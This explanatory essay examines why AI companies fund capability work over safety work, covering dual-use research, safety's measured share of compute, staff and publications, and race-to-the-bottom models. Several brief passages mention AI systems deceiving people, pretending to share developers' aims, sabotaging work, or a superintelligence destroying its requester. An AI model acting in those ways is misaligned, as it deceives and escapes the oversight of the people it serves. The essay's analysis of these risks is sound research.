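# Why institutions reward AI capability work over safety work, and how dual-use understanding can raise existential risk

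## What are capability work and safety work, and how does the balance between them affect existential risk?

Some artificial intelligence (AI) research enables computer systems to do things that once needed a person, and other research tries to keep those systems from doing harm. Companies, universities and funders pay for both, but critics argue that they reward gains in power more than gains in safety.

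Capability work is research and engineering that makes AI systems able to do more, or do it faster or more cheaply. For example, an engineer might find a way to halve the cost of training a language model (a program that learns from large amounts of text how to produce text). Safety work is research and engineering that aims to reduce the chance or severity of harm from AI systems, such as testing whether a model will explain how to make a nerve agent and retraining it until it refuses. Some writers use "safety" only for unintended harm and call protection against attackers "security". *AI Safety vs. AI Security* (2025) defends this distinction, while the *International AI Safety Report* counts malicious use as a safety matter too. The wider sense is more useful for discussing human survival, because a pathogen kills people whether someone releases it deliberately or accidentally.

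An existential risk is a risk of human extinction or of permanently destroying humanity's long-term potential. In *Existential Risks*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2002) distinguished these risks from others by their scope and intensity. The thinning of the ozone layer affected everyone, but unlike extinction, people could recover from it. In one of his examples, someone asks a superintelligence, a system far more able than any human, to solve a mathematical problem, and it turns all the matter in the solar system into a calculating device, killing the person who asked.

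More capability can raise or lower existential risk. A more capable system makes fewer mistakes, but it is also more useful to an attacker and harder to stop if its aims are wrong. The textbook summary *Safety and General Capabilities* gives the example of language models, whose improved reasoning helps them avoid harmful answers but may also make them better at deceiving people. The risk depends on how well safety keeps up with capability, so a year of excellent safety research can still leave the world in more danger if capability advanced faster.

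### Rewards and knowledge

The complaint about institutions contains two claims that need separate evidence. The first is that institutions reward capability work more than safety work. The second is that understanding sought for good reasons can unintentionally raise existential risk.

The claim about rewards rests on ordinary economics. An externality is a cost or benefit that falls on people outside a transaction, as when a factory pollutes a river and the villages downstream have to pay for clean water. A public good is something that people can enjoy whether or not they paid for it, and that one person's use does not use up. Street lighting is an example, and Bostrom calls the reduction of existential risk a global public good. A spillover is a benefit of research that goes to people who didn't pay for it. For example, if one company publishes a method for detecting false statements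 in a model's answers, its rivals can use it for free. A company therefore collects the sales from making its model more capable, but gets only a small share of the benefit from making a global disaster less likely, even though it pays the full cost of that work.

Companies fund some safety work out of self-interest. Nielsen (2026), in *Which Future?*, calls this "market-supplied safety" and points to aviation, where crashes are public and immediately cost the industry money, and where deaths per passenger have fallen by a factor of roughly 50 in 50 years. AI companies had a similar lesson in 2016, when Microsoft's chatbot Tay picked up racial slurs from Twitter users. Nielsen argues that markets do badly when harm takes decades to show, as with asbestos, or falls on third parties, as with air pollution, and he expects many of the dangers of advanced AI to have both features. The claim about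 rewards is therefore a narrow one, that companies spend too little on safety that benefits third parties.

The claim about knowledge depends on dual use, the property of knowledge or technology that can serve both beneficial and harmful ends. Quantum mechanics, for example, helped bring about the semiconductor and also underlies nuclear weapons. Nielsen argues that any deep enough understanding of the world is "intrinsically dual use", and biology illustrates his reasoning. Designers of gene therapies want viruses that evade the immune system and carry a healthy gene into a patient's cells. To build them, they must learn to control immune evasion, and someone with bad intentions can often use the same control to cause harm, even if everyone who developed it meant well. Nielsen concedes that the argument is a heuristic, and that whether deeper understanding brings more good than harm is an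 empirical question about our universe.

Paying for more safety research may not be enough to reduce existential risk, because much of that research is dual-use and also advances capabilities. Suppose a funder pays for a method that makes a model follow instructions more reliably. The model becomes safer for ordinary users, but also easier to sell. The sales pay for a larger successor, which arrives earlier than it otherwise would and leaves less time to solve the problems the method did not address. In Nielsen's judgement, which is informed but does not rest on a count, nearly all technical alignment work at the leading companies (work on making AI systems do what their developers and users intend) serves their business in this way. This includes reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains a model towards the answers people prefer.

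Good results can also backfire by changing what people believe. *Representation Engineering* (2023), a paper on reading and steering a model's internal workings, includes the researchers' answers to a questionnaire about the dangers of their own work. They wrote that people might worry less about models that only pretend to share their developers' aims, and that companies or countries might then race harder.

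Safety funding may still do far more good than harm. But the size of the budget is a poor guide to its effect, which depends on how much each project adds to safety beyond what companies would have done anyway, and how much it also adds to capability.

### The order in which technologies arrive

One response is to focus less on how much research the world does and more on the order in which its results appear. In a 2002 paper, Bostrom called this differential technological development, which means slowing dangerous technologies and speeding up beneficial ones, especially those that reduce the hazards of other technologies.

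He first argued that governments probably cannot prevent a technology that promises large profits and needs no rare materials or big factories. A leaky ban may be good enough for ozone-destroying chemicals, but with a machine that copies itself in the wild, a single breach could end humanity. People can still affect how fast each technology develops, and therefore the order in which technologies arrive.

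The order in which technologies arrive matters because much of the danger lies in the gap between a threat and the defence against it. Suppose an engineered virus will become easy to make in ten years and a vaccine against it will take fifteen, leaving the world unprotected for five years. If funders bring the vaccine forward by three years and regulators delay the virus by two, the gap closes, although both technologies still arrive. In *Differential Technology Development*, Sandberg argues that the New World would have escaped massive pandemics if people had invented vaccines before long sea voyages began, and he sees no strong reason why vaccines had to come later.

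*Differential technology development* (Sandbrink, Hobbs and colleagues, 2022), which Sandberg co-wrote, restated the idea for governments and research funders. It examines how technologies affect one another and how to use those interactions by changing the technologies' relative timing. It distinguishes technologies that increase risk from three kinds that can reduce it. A safety technology modifies the risky technology itself, as a code lock does on a nuclear warhead. A defensive technology leaves the risky one as it is and limits the damage, as a vaccine does. A substitute delivers the same benefit with less risk, as solar power does when it replaces coal. Solar power is also the best evidence that patient support can change timing. By Sandberg's figures, the price of a solar module has dropped by about 20 per cent with every doubling of the total volume shipped.

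The approach works only if people can tell in advance which technologies raise risk and can then change their timing. Sandbrink and colleagues judge both "sometimes viable". They have also become more modest about the approach. In the October 2022 version of their paper, they proposed it as a "responsible innovation principle", but by December 2023 they had retitled the paper to call it a "consideration" and described it as one lens among others.

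It is hard to predict which technologies will prove protective. In the 1960s the Soviet physicist Pyotr Ufimtsev worked on surfaces that do not reflect radar, and military censors let him publish because they saw no use for the work. American engineers translated his book and drew on it to design the stealth bomber. Nielsen (2024), in *Notes on Differential Technological Development*, doubts that even well-informed people can agree on which technologies are defensive. A missile shield is built for defence, but it also lets a country strike first with less fear of retaliation. Bostrom himself thought superintelligence was worth developing early, because it could help against other threats such as self-replicating nanomachines. Nielsen suspects that few people would now class work on superintelligence as protective, and he notes that it would make things worse if it helped attackers more than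 defenders.

He also thinks Bostrom gave up on bans too quickly, because an imperfect ban can still be worth having, just as most people want a lock even though it won't stop a determined burglar. Sandberg's survey of past bans partly supports both views. No ban has been completely effective, but bans have worked reasonably well where a technology needs large, visible facilities or where few people want it. They tend to fail where the technology is cheap, easy to spread and profitable.

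Sandberg thinks the prescription is very clear for AI, since powerful AI that arrived before a method of making it safe would probably be disastrous. Muehlhauser and Salamon, quoted in Center on Long-Term Risk's *Differential Intellectual Progress as a Positive-Sum Project*, likewise recommended that progress on AI safety outpace progress on capability. But Sandberg also warns that the strategy works less well for general-purpose technologies, whose effects are hard to predict, and AI is among the most general-purpose technologies. The advice is also hard to follow unless funders can tell safety work from capability work.

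### Can anyone separate safety from capability?

Some researchers think capability work and safety work can't be cleanly separated. The forum post *Alignment and capabilities* gives the example of a chess program whose owner wants it to win. An improvement that helps the program win more often makes it both more capable and better aligned with what its owner wants. *Capabilities ∩ alignment research* suggests projects that advance both. OpenAI's *Planning for AGI and beyond* calls it a "false dichotomy" to discuss the two separately, because the company's best safety work came from working with its most capable models.

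Automated research ties capability work and safety work more closely together. In *Built for broad benefit*, OpenAI expects to need AI systems as partners to make enough progress on alignment, which would make capability an input to safety. Fortune (2026), by contrast, reports that safety experts fear systems able to design their successors would improve in other respects faster than anyone could align them.

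But OpenAI's *Planning for AGI and beyond* also says the ratio of safety progress to capability progress should increase, and tracking that ratio requires distinguishing between the two.

People who defend the distinction draw it either by purpose or by measured effect. *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026) gives a version of the test by purpose. Mainstream AI research demonstrates what a system can do, usually on average, whereas alignment research has to show what nobody can make the system do, in the worst case. A test score of 99.9 per cent is fine for a product, but a safety claim depends on the other 0.1 per cent. This is a real difference in what researchers must prove, but it leaves open what effects their results will have once other people have them, and the claim about knowledge is about those effects.

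Hendrycks and Mazeika, in *X-Risk Analysis for AI Research* (2022), prefer to judge research by its effect, and ask researchers to show that their work improves the balance between safety and general capability. More cautiously, they suggest that safety researchers avoid capability externalities, which are gains in general capability that come as a side effect of safety work. *GPT-NeoX-20B* (2022) uses similar reasoning to justify releasing an open language model. Its developers considered the risk acceptable because they expected the release to contribute little to research that pushes the state of the art.

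Judging work by its effect requires measurement, and the results can cast doubt on a field's safety claims. For example, *Safetywashing* (2024) reported that chat models' scores for matching human preferences closely track their general capability. A better balance between safety and capability also does not guarantee lower risk. If safety measures became three times as effective while capability doubled, the ratio would improve, but the new systems might still be more dangerous than the old ones, because the protection a system needs may grow faster than its abilities.

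The chess example is much less persuasive for systems that can do things their owners or the public do not want. Two models may be equally able to write a computer virus, but they differ in safety if one writes it on request and the other refuses. In *Defining alignment research*, Ngo (2024) treats alignment and capability primarily as properties of AI systems and calls the usual division between two kinds of research "fairly confused". This approach seems better because the two properties can be distinguished even when research projects cannot be sorted into two kinds, and a single project can change both properties by different amounts.

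### Disagreement about the size of the risk

Experts disagree deeply about how large the existential risk from AI is. Nielsen (2025), in *ASI existential risk*, attributes the disagreement mainly to different assumptions, and rejects the common explanation that each side follows its own interest. Many sceptics dismiss the whole risk because they find it implausible that a machine would escape human control. Nielsen thinks the danger comes from the power that superintelligent systems would give people, including those who want to do harm. He finds one sceptical reply stronger than the others, that institutions will deal with threats as they appear, as they did with damage to the ozone layer. But he doubts that institutions could adapt quickly enough if superintelligence sped up the discovery of new weapons. People who expect slower progress have less reason to share this doubt.

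The question about incentives does not depend on who is right. Nielsen's analysis extends to catastrophes that would kill hundreds of millions of people without ending the species. Sandberg expects language models to enable new kinds of scams and disinformation, which are far less severe harms. The victim of a scam is not a party to the sale of the model used to write it, so the seller has the same weak incentive to spend money protecting her, whatever the odds of extinction.

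## How much effort goes to safety compared with capability?

Safety work gets a small share of the effort by every available measure. It used about 6 per cent of one leading company's research computing power in one week of July 2026. It accounts for about 3 per cent of staff at four such companies and just under 3 per cent of published AI research. The definition of safety work differs between these figures, so they show only the rough size of the imbalance.

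### Computing power

Training and testing AI models takes compute, the processing time of large numbers of specialised chips. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, says customers want more compute than it can supply, according to *Anthropic's IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* in Tom's Hardware. The company therefore cannot sell the chip time it spends on safety research, or use it to train a better model.

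In September 2026 Anthropic published *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, which estimates how the company divides its compute. In a sample week, safety took about 6 per cent of the compute for AI research, and about 12 per cent within the research that AI itself carried out, according to a Reuters report in The Business Times, *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work*. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* gives the dates of that week as 13 to 20 July.

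Some coverage misreports the 12 per cent figure. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July* (2026) describes it as the share of research compute that went to AI-driven research of every kind. Reuters and *Anthropic propone tres mediciones para comprender el ritmo de desarrollo* (Infobae, 2026) describe it as safety's share of AI-driven research. On that reading, safety's share of the remaining research must have been below 6 per cent. This may be because the largest training runs, which are compute-heavy capability work, are mostly not AI-driven.

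Both percentages depend on how Anthropic classified work that serves both safety and capability. When compute advanced both equally, Anthropic counted it as capability work, which is why it calls the estimates conservative. Suppose that, of every 100 hours of chip time, 6 went mainly to safety, 10 served both equally and 84 went mainly to capability. Anthropic's rule would give safety 6 per cent, while splitting the mixed hours evenly would give it 11 per cent. The actual difference between the two methods depends on how much mixed work the company does.

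A stricter rule would lower the number instead. *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Dean and Larsen, 2026) proposes that companies publish audited accounts of their compute, with any work that improves capability counted as capability work. Under that rule, a project meant mainly for safety would count as capability work if it also made the model more useful, as RLHF does.

Dean and Larsen concede that a crisp definition is hard to give. Westover and Sheffield (2026), in *How should we define "capabilities activities" for the purpose of pacing?*, think the boundaries are too fuzzy for any classification to track perfectly what improves capability. They would rather label harmless work as capability than miss work that speeds up AI progress. That makes sense for someone trying to limit capability work, but using the same labels to measure effort would understate safety work. Two people classifying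 the same company's work in good faith could therefore report quite different shares.

Measuring effort by compute also favours capability. Safety research usually needs less compute than training a very large model, according to Infobae. Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* reports Anthropic's caveat that some safety research depends more on human expertise. A researcher who spends a month reading a model's answers for signs of deception uses hardly any compute, so hiring ten more people like her would barely change safety's share.

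A small share can still be a lot of money. Tom's Hardware estimates that Anthropic spent at least $5.9 billion on compute for training, research and internal use in the first half of 2026. If 6 per cent of that went to safety, the total was around $350 million. This is only an order-of-magnitude estimate, because the sample week fell just after those six months and "internal use" includes more than AI research.

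The estimate also covers only one week at one company, and the company made it itself. Anthropic plans to publish such figures regularly and to give independent evaluators access to monitor them, which would help. It did not disclose its spending on safety research in its draft prospectus for investors, according to The Indian Express' *$2 trillion valuation, catastrophic AI risks*, although it said there that this research competes with model development for compute, money and skilled researchers. For comparison, OpenAI promised in 2023 to devote 20 per cent of its computing power to safety research.

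### Staff

In March 2026, the Bloomberg columnist Parmy Olson reported in *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don't* (Olson, 2026) that the business intelligence firm Glass.ai had identified 373 people working full time on safety at OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and xAI. They made up about 3.4 per cent of the companies' more than 11,000 employees. Olson had asked Glass.ai for the count after the leading companies declined to say how many people they employed on safety.

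Glass.ai searched LinkedIn profiles, company websites, news articles and other public pages. It defined safety broadly, including security and work to stop chatbots from feeding users' delusions. It also counted people with vague titles such as "member of technical staff", people on temporary safety fellowships, and outsiders rewarded for finding software flaws. But it could easily miss employees who say little about their work online. Olson calls the result a rough approximation.

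OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic all said the estimate was too low, but none offered a better number. Anthropic objected that safety was part of the work of all its key teams, and that the estimate of 119 people for Anthropic "materially understates" how many work on reducing risk. xAI did not reply. Anthropic's objection is reasonable, since an engineer who builds a filter against dangerous requests may belong to a product team. But the companies have the payroll records and could settle the matter by publishing a count and explaining whom it includes.

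The total of 11,000 is also a poor comparison because it includes people who do neither safety nor capability work. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the industry, analysed job advertisements and found that sales and related jobs made up 31 per cent of open posts at Anthropic and 28 per cent at OpenAI. Open posts show whom a company wants to hire rather than whom it employs, but they suggest that a large part of the workforce sells the product.

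Even after generous corrections for both problems, capability workers would far outnumber safety workers. If Glass.ai missed half of the safety staff, and half of all employees do neither kind of work, about 750 of the remaining 5,500 people, or 14 per cent, would work on safety. There would be about six capability workers for each safety worker. The two groups would be equal only if a large part of ordinary engineering counted as safety work.

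Counts of the whole field vary even more with the definition. *AI safety field growth analysis 2025*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, estimated that technical safety research had 620 full-time equivalents in 2025 (two half-time researchers count as one). An older growth model had predicted 484. The post estimated 30 at Google DeepMind and 15 at OpenAI, far fewer than one would expect from Glass.ai's total for the four companies. Much of the difference arises because the post covers teams working full time on technical safety or on interpretability, which is research into how a trained model produces its outputs, and leaves out staff who work on safety only some of the time. It also infers the size of some teams from their published research. Without a matching count of capability researchers, the estimate can't be used to calculate safety's share of AI research.

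### Publications

Papers are easier to count than people because they are public. The Emerging Technology Observatory (ETO), Georgetown University's research-tracking project, uses a computer model to identify articles on AI safety. Its latest data cover 2019 to 2024 and include 11,829 safety articles with at least one American author, which ETO gives as 21 per cent of the world's total. That implies about 56,000 safety articles worldwide. ETO's *Announcing Updates to the Research Almanac* reports nearly 200,000 articles on AI in medicine, roughly 10 per cent of AI research in English, which implies about 2 million AI articles. Safety's share is therefore a little under 3 per cent, though this estimate relies on rounded figures.

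Earlier editions put the share at about 2 per cent. ETO's *Still a drop in the bucket* reports that the yearly number of safety articles grew by 312 per cent between 2018 and 2023, but safety made up only about 2 per cent of AI research over those years. The apparent rise since then may be real, but rounding and ETO's improvements to its database could account for part of it.

No journal or archive has an accepted category for AI safety, so ETO wrote its own definition, and it admits that its model sometimes picks out articles that do not belong. The definition is also broad enough that ETO's *The state of global AI safety research* counted groups of papers on gender bias, algorithmic fairness and data poisoning (corrupting the examples a model learns from). These are real harms, but a funder worried about human extinction would find much less than 3 per cent of AI research directly relevant.

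The count leaves out articles published only in Chinese and research that companies don't publish. The second omission matters a great deal because publication counts mostly measure universities and large established firms, and give little information about the companies that train the most capable models. The ten companies with the most safety articles include Robert Bosch, the German car-parts and appliance maker, with 93, but neither OpenAI nor Anthropic.

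The share is higher at the three main machine-learning conferences, where competition to publish is fiercest. Safety papers rose from 0.3 per cent of those accepted in 2019 to 8.3 per cent at the two conferences counted so far in 2026. A language model classified the papers by title and abstract. It counted fairness separately, so a looser definition of safety does not explain the higher share. The conferences also accept few of the applied papers, such as those on reading medical scans, that add to ETO's total. Safety has become a more normal subject for academic AI researchers, but it still accounts for about one paper in twelve at these conferences.

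### What AI researchers want

In late 2023, the research group AI Impacts surveyed 2,778 people who had published at leading AI conferences. About 70 per cent said society should give AI safety research higher priority than it then had, up from 49 per cent in the group's 2016 survey (Katja Grace et al., *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, 2024).

The questionnaire defined safety research as work aimed mainly at reducing risks, beyond any reduction that comes from improving capability, so respondents were supporting more than better products. Their answers also carry some weight because many of them work on capability and would not obviously gain from a shift in priorities.

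But respondents were not asked to give anything up. A researcher can support more safety work in general and still oppose moving money from her own laboratory to pay for it. Most of the people invited did not reply, and those who worry about AI may have been more likely to do so. The answers also depend on how much safety work each respondent thought was already being done, and in 2023 there was even less public information about that than there is now.

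### When would a low share mean too little?

Society spends too little on AI safety if another dollar would prevent more than a dollar's worth of harm. None of the shares measures that, so a small share doesn't by itself show neglect. Door locks cost a tiny fraction of the price of a house, and most owners would gain little from spending ten times as much on them.

Whether to fund more safety research depends on how much it would reduce the risk, which safety's share of the budget doesn't show. If an extra $100 million of research reduced the chance of a $10 trillion disaster by one in 10,000, the expected saving would be $1 billion, ten times the cost, so the world should spend the money. If it reduced the chance by only one in a million, the expected saving would be $10 million, and the money would do more good elsewhere. Safety's share of the budget could be 6 per cent in both cases. Anthropic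 describes the returns on its own safety investments as unclear in its draft prospectus, according to The Indian Express.

Headcount is also a weak guide to results. Olson says that a core team of about a dozen of DeepMind's roughly 4,000 staff did most of the work behind its breakthrough in protein folding, which won its chief executive a share of a Nobel Prize. She offers this as an example of publicity exceeding effort, but it equally shows that a few people can solve some important problems. Nobody knows whether making advanced AI safe is one of them. If it is much harder, even a 30 per cent share could be too little.

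If several companies published figures over time, using the same definition and with an outsider checking the results, one could see whether safety's share fell as competition grew. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) observes that existing data are mainly capability tests, which may not reveal whether automating research speeds up capability more than safety. The paper proposes tracking, among other things, how much research spending goes to capital rather than labour. This would help interpret the compute figures, because if companies replaced capability researchers with chips faster than they replaced safety researchers, safety's share of compute would fall even if nobody had cut a safety project.

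Finding out what additional safety work achieves would give more direct evidence. A company could publish the safety projects it turned down for lack of compute or staff, and what it expected them to achieve. It could also double the size of a safety team and see whether the team found more serious faults before release.

Anthropic could run a cheaper test using its monitoring of its own AI agents, programs that carry out long tasks with little help. Mint reports that one of the company's systems flags about 100,000 records of agents' activity a week for further automated review, and that about 50 of the most urgent cases reach a person. The company could have people read a random sample of the other flagged records. If they found serious misbehaviour that the automated review had missed, hiring more reviewers would clearly improve safety, but if they found almost none, the money would be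 better spent on another part of the problem.

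## Why would competing companies spend too little on safety?

When a company develops AI faster, it keeps most of the extra profit but bears only part of the cost if the technology causes a catastrophe. Suppose launching a model three months early earns a company $1 billion and raises the chance of a $10 trillion disaster by one in 1,000. The expected cost to the world is $10 billion. But a company worth $500 billion can't lose more than $500 billion, so its own expected loss is at most $500 million, and launching early is profitable.

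Economists call a company judgment-proof when it could not pay for all the harm it might cause. Trout (2025), in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, lists this among the reasons why companies in any industry may take too little care. (Trout works for the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, which has an interest in the subject.)

A company has no reason to count the losses that a catastrophe would cause its rivals or the public. If the same disaster would ruin three equal companies, the one that speeds up counts only its own loss, which is a third of the industry's total, and none of the public's. Rivals' reputations would suffer too. Trout discusses an AI accident comparable to the 1979 reactor accident at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania, and such an accident would harm the reputation of the whole industry, not only that of the company responsible.

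Spillovers weaken the incentive to do safety research in particular. Suppose a method for catching sabotage by AI systems costs $100 million to develop and would save each of five companies $40 million in accident costs. The method is worth $200 million to the industry but only $40 million to the company that develops it, so no company develops it. Trout thinks such spillovers and high upfront costs lead frontier AI companies to do too little safety research.

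Companies favour capability work partly because they gain more from keeping it secret. A company that finds a cheaper way to train models can hide the method and sell the models. But if it hides a way to prevent a global catastrophe, a rival's system could still cause one. The company therefore has good reason to give the method away, which leaves it little hope of earning back what it spent. Spillovers alone don't explain the preference for capability, because rivals copy capability findings too.

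### A race to the bottom

Competition gives companies a reason to spend less on safety, because a careful company may lose to a careless one. Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013) used a small mathematical model in *Racing to the Precipice* to work out how far competing teams would cut their precautions.

In the model, n teams compete to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a capability c, a random number between 0 and μ with every value equally likely, and chooses a safety level s, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest c − s wins, so adding a unit of safety slows a team as much as losing a unit of capability. The winner's AI works safely with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster.

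A team gets a payoff of 1 if it wins safely, 0 if there is a disaster, and 1 − e if a rival wins safely. Armstrong and colleagues call e "enmity". At e = 0, a team doesn't mind who wins as long as the win is safe, and at e = 1, it considers a rival's safe win as bad as a disaster.

Suppose that no team knows any team's capability, including its own. Armstrong and colleagues thought this was close to the situation in 2013, when researchers knew their resources but not how hard AI would be to build. We want to find a Nash equilibrium, a set of choices where no team can gain by changing only its own. If all teams choose the same safety level s, each wins with probability 1/n. Now suppose one team considers cutting its safety by a tiny amount, ε.

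The cut lets the team overtake its best rival if the team's capability was less than ε below the rival's. The chance of this is ε/μ wherever the rival's capability lies, because capabilities are spread evenly from 0 to μ. Winning is worth s to the team, while a rival's win is worth s(1 − e), so each extra win gains the team the difference, se. The expected gain from the cut is therefore εse/μ.

The cost arises in the races that the team would have won anyway. It wins these with probability 1/n, and each is now more likely to end in disaster by ε, so the expected cost is ε/n. At the equilibrium the gain equals the cost:

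se/μ = 1/n, so s = μ/(ne).

Safety can't exceed 1, so the full formula, as in the paper, is s = min(1, μ/(ne)). With μ = e = 1, two teams each choose a safety level of 0.5, which gives a 50 per cent chance of disaster, and five teams each choose 0.2, which gives an 80 per cent chance. Extra teams raise the danger because a team's lack of safety matters only if it wins. With more teams, each is less likely to win and so has less to lose by being unsafe.

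Suppose two teams, again with μ = e = 1, both start with a safety level of 0.9. Each wins half the time, for an expected payoff of 0.45. If one team cuts its safety to 0.8, it wins 59.5 per cent of the time and its expected payoff rises to 0.476. Its rival has the same reason to cut. Both teams stop cutting at 0.5, where each has an expected payoff of 0.25 and would lower it to 0.238 by cutting further to 0.4. If both had kept to complete safety, each would have had an expected payoff of 0.5.

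Competing teams are safer when they are less hostile to each other. If enmity (e) falls from 1 to 0.5, two teams choose complete safety, but five teams still choose a safety level of only 0.4. Risk also falls when skill matters more to the outcome (a higher μ), because skimping on safety then does less to help a team win.

Armstrong and colleagues also worked out what happens when teams know more. With μ = e = 1, their formulas give these chances of disaster:

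| What the teams know | Two teams | Five teams |
|---|---|---|
| No team knows any capability | 50% | 80% |
| Each team knows only its own | 67% | 83% |
| Every team knows every capability | 67% | 83% |

A team that knows it is weak has little chance of winning unless it takes risks. When all capabilities are public, the strongest team always wins, and it chooses a safety level of Δ/e, up to a maximum of 1, where Δ is its lead over the second team. A close race is therefore dangerous, and with five teams the average lead is only a sixth of the range of capability.

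The pattern has exceptions. When enmity between teams is low and skill matters little, it can be safer for teams to know each other's capabilities than to know only their own. When teams know only their own capabilities and skill matters a lot, adding teams can reduce the risk, because a weak team is then less likely to win.

The percentages illustrate a mechanism and are not forecasts. In the model, teams choose once and never see how their rivals respond, and only the winner can cause a disaster. Nobody has measured μ or e for real companies.

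### More companies and bigger prizes

The 2013 model assigns each team's capability at random. In *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026) instead let companies divide scarce resources between speed and safety. The companies are racing to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning systems that perform a wide range of mental tasks at least as well as people. In their model, when a fixed pool of resources is split among more companies, the companies devote a larger share of it to speed, which makes a catastrophe more likely if AGI arrives.

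They also find that once the number of companies passes a critical level, companies keep racing even though achieving AGI has a negative expected value for them. In the University of Chicago's *Competition may push AI firms to favor speed over safety*, Dziuda explains that a catastrophe would hit a company whether or not it took part in the race, so it may as well try to win.

For example, suppose that AGI is worth $10 billion to the winner and that a catastrophe would cost each of two companies $50 billion. One company is already building AGI, with a 20 per cent chance of catastrophe, so the other expects to lose $10 billion if it stays out. If it enters, the chance of catastrophe rises to 25 per cent and its expected loss from catastrophe rises to $12.5 billion, but it also gains an even chance of winning if there is no catastrophe, which is worth $3.75 billion. Entering therefore reduces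 its expected loss to $8.75 billion, although both companies would prefer that nobody built AGI.

This is one reason executives might sincerely warn about AI while spending billions on it, and might welcome a rule that also binds their competitors. But a company that expected the rule to hurt smaller rivals would also welcome it, so public support for regulation doesn't show which motive a company has.

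In this model, giving each company more resources always brings AGI sooner. With few companies, it can also lower the risk, because each can fund safety as well as speed. Above the critical number of companies, extra resources raise the risk.

*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) separates the effect of shared danger from that of the commercial prize. In it, companies choose what share of their computing power to devote to capability research during a "takeoff period", which runs from the first AI that can automate machine-learning engineering to one that surpasses human scientists in every field. Slower research leaves more time for safety knowledge to build up, but also more months with dangerous systems in use. A catastrophe at any company destroys the value of all of them.

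The central quantity is how much an extra month of delay must reduce the danger before a company accepts it. A month's delay costs a company r in postponed profits. It also costs κ(N − 1)π/N in lower odds of winning the prize, where N is the number of companies, κ measures how much a month's head start improves a company's odds, and π is the prize's share of the industry's value. Each company counts only 1/N of the danger that its own speed adds, so the reduction has to be N times as large as these costs:

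Nr + κ(N − 1)π.

A common rule that delays every company equally leaves their odds unchanged and takes account of all the danger, so the reduction needs to be only r. With Gan's numbers, a racing company demands a reduction of 8.3 per cent a month and the common rule only 0.25 per cent. The results for several cases are as follows:

| Case | Computing power used for capability research | Length of takeoff period | Chance of catastrophe |
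|---|---|---|---|
| Three companies racing | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| Three companies, with a prize that doesn't depend on speed | 0.33% | 55 months | 12% |
| Common rule for all companies | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |
| Two companies racing | 11% | 28 months | 53% |
| Four or five companies racing | 95% | 15 months | 81% |
| Three companies racing, with a head start half as valuable | 8% | 29 months | 49% |

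The common rule maximises the companies' joint profit and gives no weight to the public. So even an industry that cared only about money would choose to go much more slowly if its companies could act together. But the rule in the table almost stops capability research, which every company would be reluctant to accept. If the rule can delay arrival by at most 12 months, the chance of catastrophe falls only to 47 per cent.

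These numbers are much less certain than the reasoning behind them. Gan took the 18 months and the 75 per cent from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and calls them illustrative. Gan chose the value of a head start so that three racing companies would spend half their computing power on capability research. Halving that value lowers the share to 8 per cent, so the predicted speed of the race depends heavily on a number nobody knows.

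The share of the added risk that comes from competition for the prize depends on the order of the calculation. Removing that competition first closes about 91 per cent of the gap in risk between racing and the common rule. If companies first start to count all the danger they add, competition for the prize accounts for only 39 per cent of the gap. Neither figure alone is the right one, because competition and the failure to count all the danger multiply each other's effects.

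Gan also finds that companies offset part of any safety improvement by going faster. If safety research became 25 per cent more productive and no company changed speed, the chance of catastrophe would fall from 75 to 63 per cent. But racing companies would move more computing power into capability research, so the chance would fall only to 66 per cent.

The models differ on whether one company can slow its rivals by slowing down itself. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues find that if one company credibly commits to caution, its rivals should slow down too. In Gan's model, when one company holds back a little, its rivals slow down only if the prize is large compared with what each company keeps regardless of who wins. If the prize is smaller, they speed up. In the three-company case, rivals do slow down when one company holds back a lot, but only partially.

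### When self-interest is enough

Companies may also slow down without a rule requiring it, if the danger to their own profits is high enough. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) studies two companies that can change speed at any time, from 0 (pausing) to 1 (racing). Safety advances at a fixed speed g, between 0 and 1, whatever the companies do. When the leading company's capability exceeds safety, a disaster becomes possible, and a wider gap can make it more likely. A disaster permanently ends both companies' profits.

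Until then, a company's profit grows at rate α as its own capability rises and shrinks at rate β as its rival's does. If both companies slow from full speed to g, each gives up profit growth of (1 − g)(α − β). If only one slows, it gives up more, (1 − g)α, because its rival keeps advancing. Fudenberg and Koh express the danger of racing as a single average rate of disaster, and the companies' choices depend on how these two amounts compare with that rate.

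If the danger is below (1 − g)(α − β), companies do better by racing than by going slowly together, and lasting restraint is impossible in the main version of the model. If the danger is above (1 − g)α, a company would gain by slowing down for a while even if its rival always raced, so a permanent race by both is no longer an equilibrium. Between these values, racing and restraint are both equilibria, and the outcome depends on what each company expects the other to do.

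In one of their examples, α = 2, β = 1 and g = 0.5, so the two thresholds are 0.5 and 1. The danger is 0.9, which falls between them. When the companies start level, each gets a payoff of 0.40 if both keep pace with safety and about 0.345 if both race. But a company with a small lead gets only 0.340 if it slows until its rival catches up and then has to race again. Both companies would prefer mutual restraint, but neither should slow down first unless it expects the other to follow.

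This challenges the claim that competition always ends in a race, but it doesn't show that companies would be as careful as everyone else needs them to be. The companies in the model care only about their own profits. A 1 per cent yearly chance of catastrophe would hardly slow a company whose profits double every year, but it would expose humanity to an almost one in ten chance of catastrophe within a decade.

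Secrecy makes restraint harder when the danger is between the two thresholds. Suppose each company sees a rival's progress only when the rival releases a model, six months after building it. If g = 0.5, a company that secretly races for those six months gains a lead worth three months of full-speed work before its rival can respond. Fudenberg and Koh find that when the danger has a ceiling below the upper threshold, restraint survives only if the delay is short enough. They suggest that outside evaluators working inside the companies could shorten the delay.

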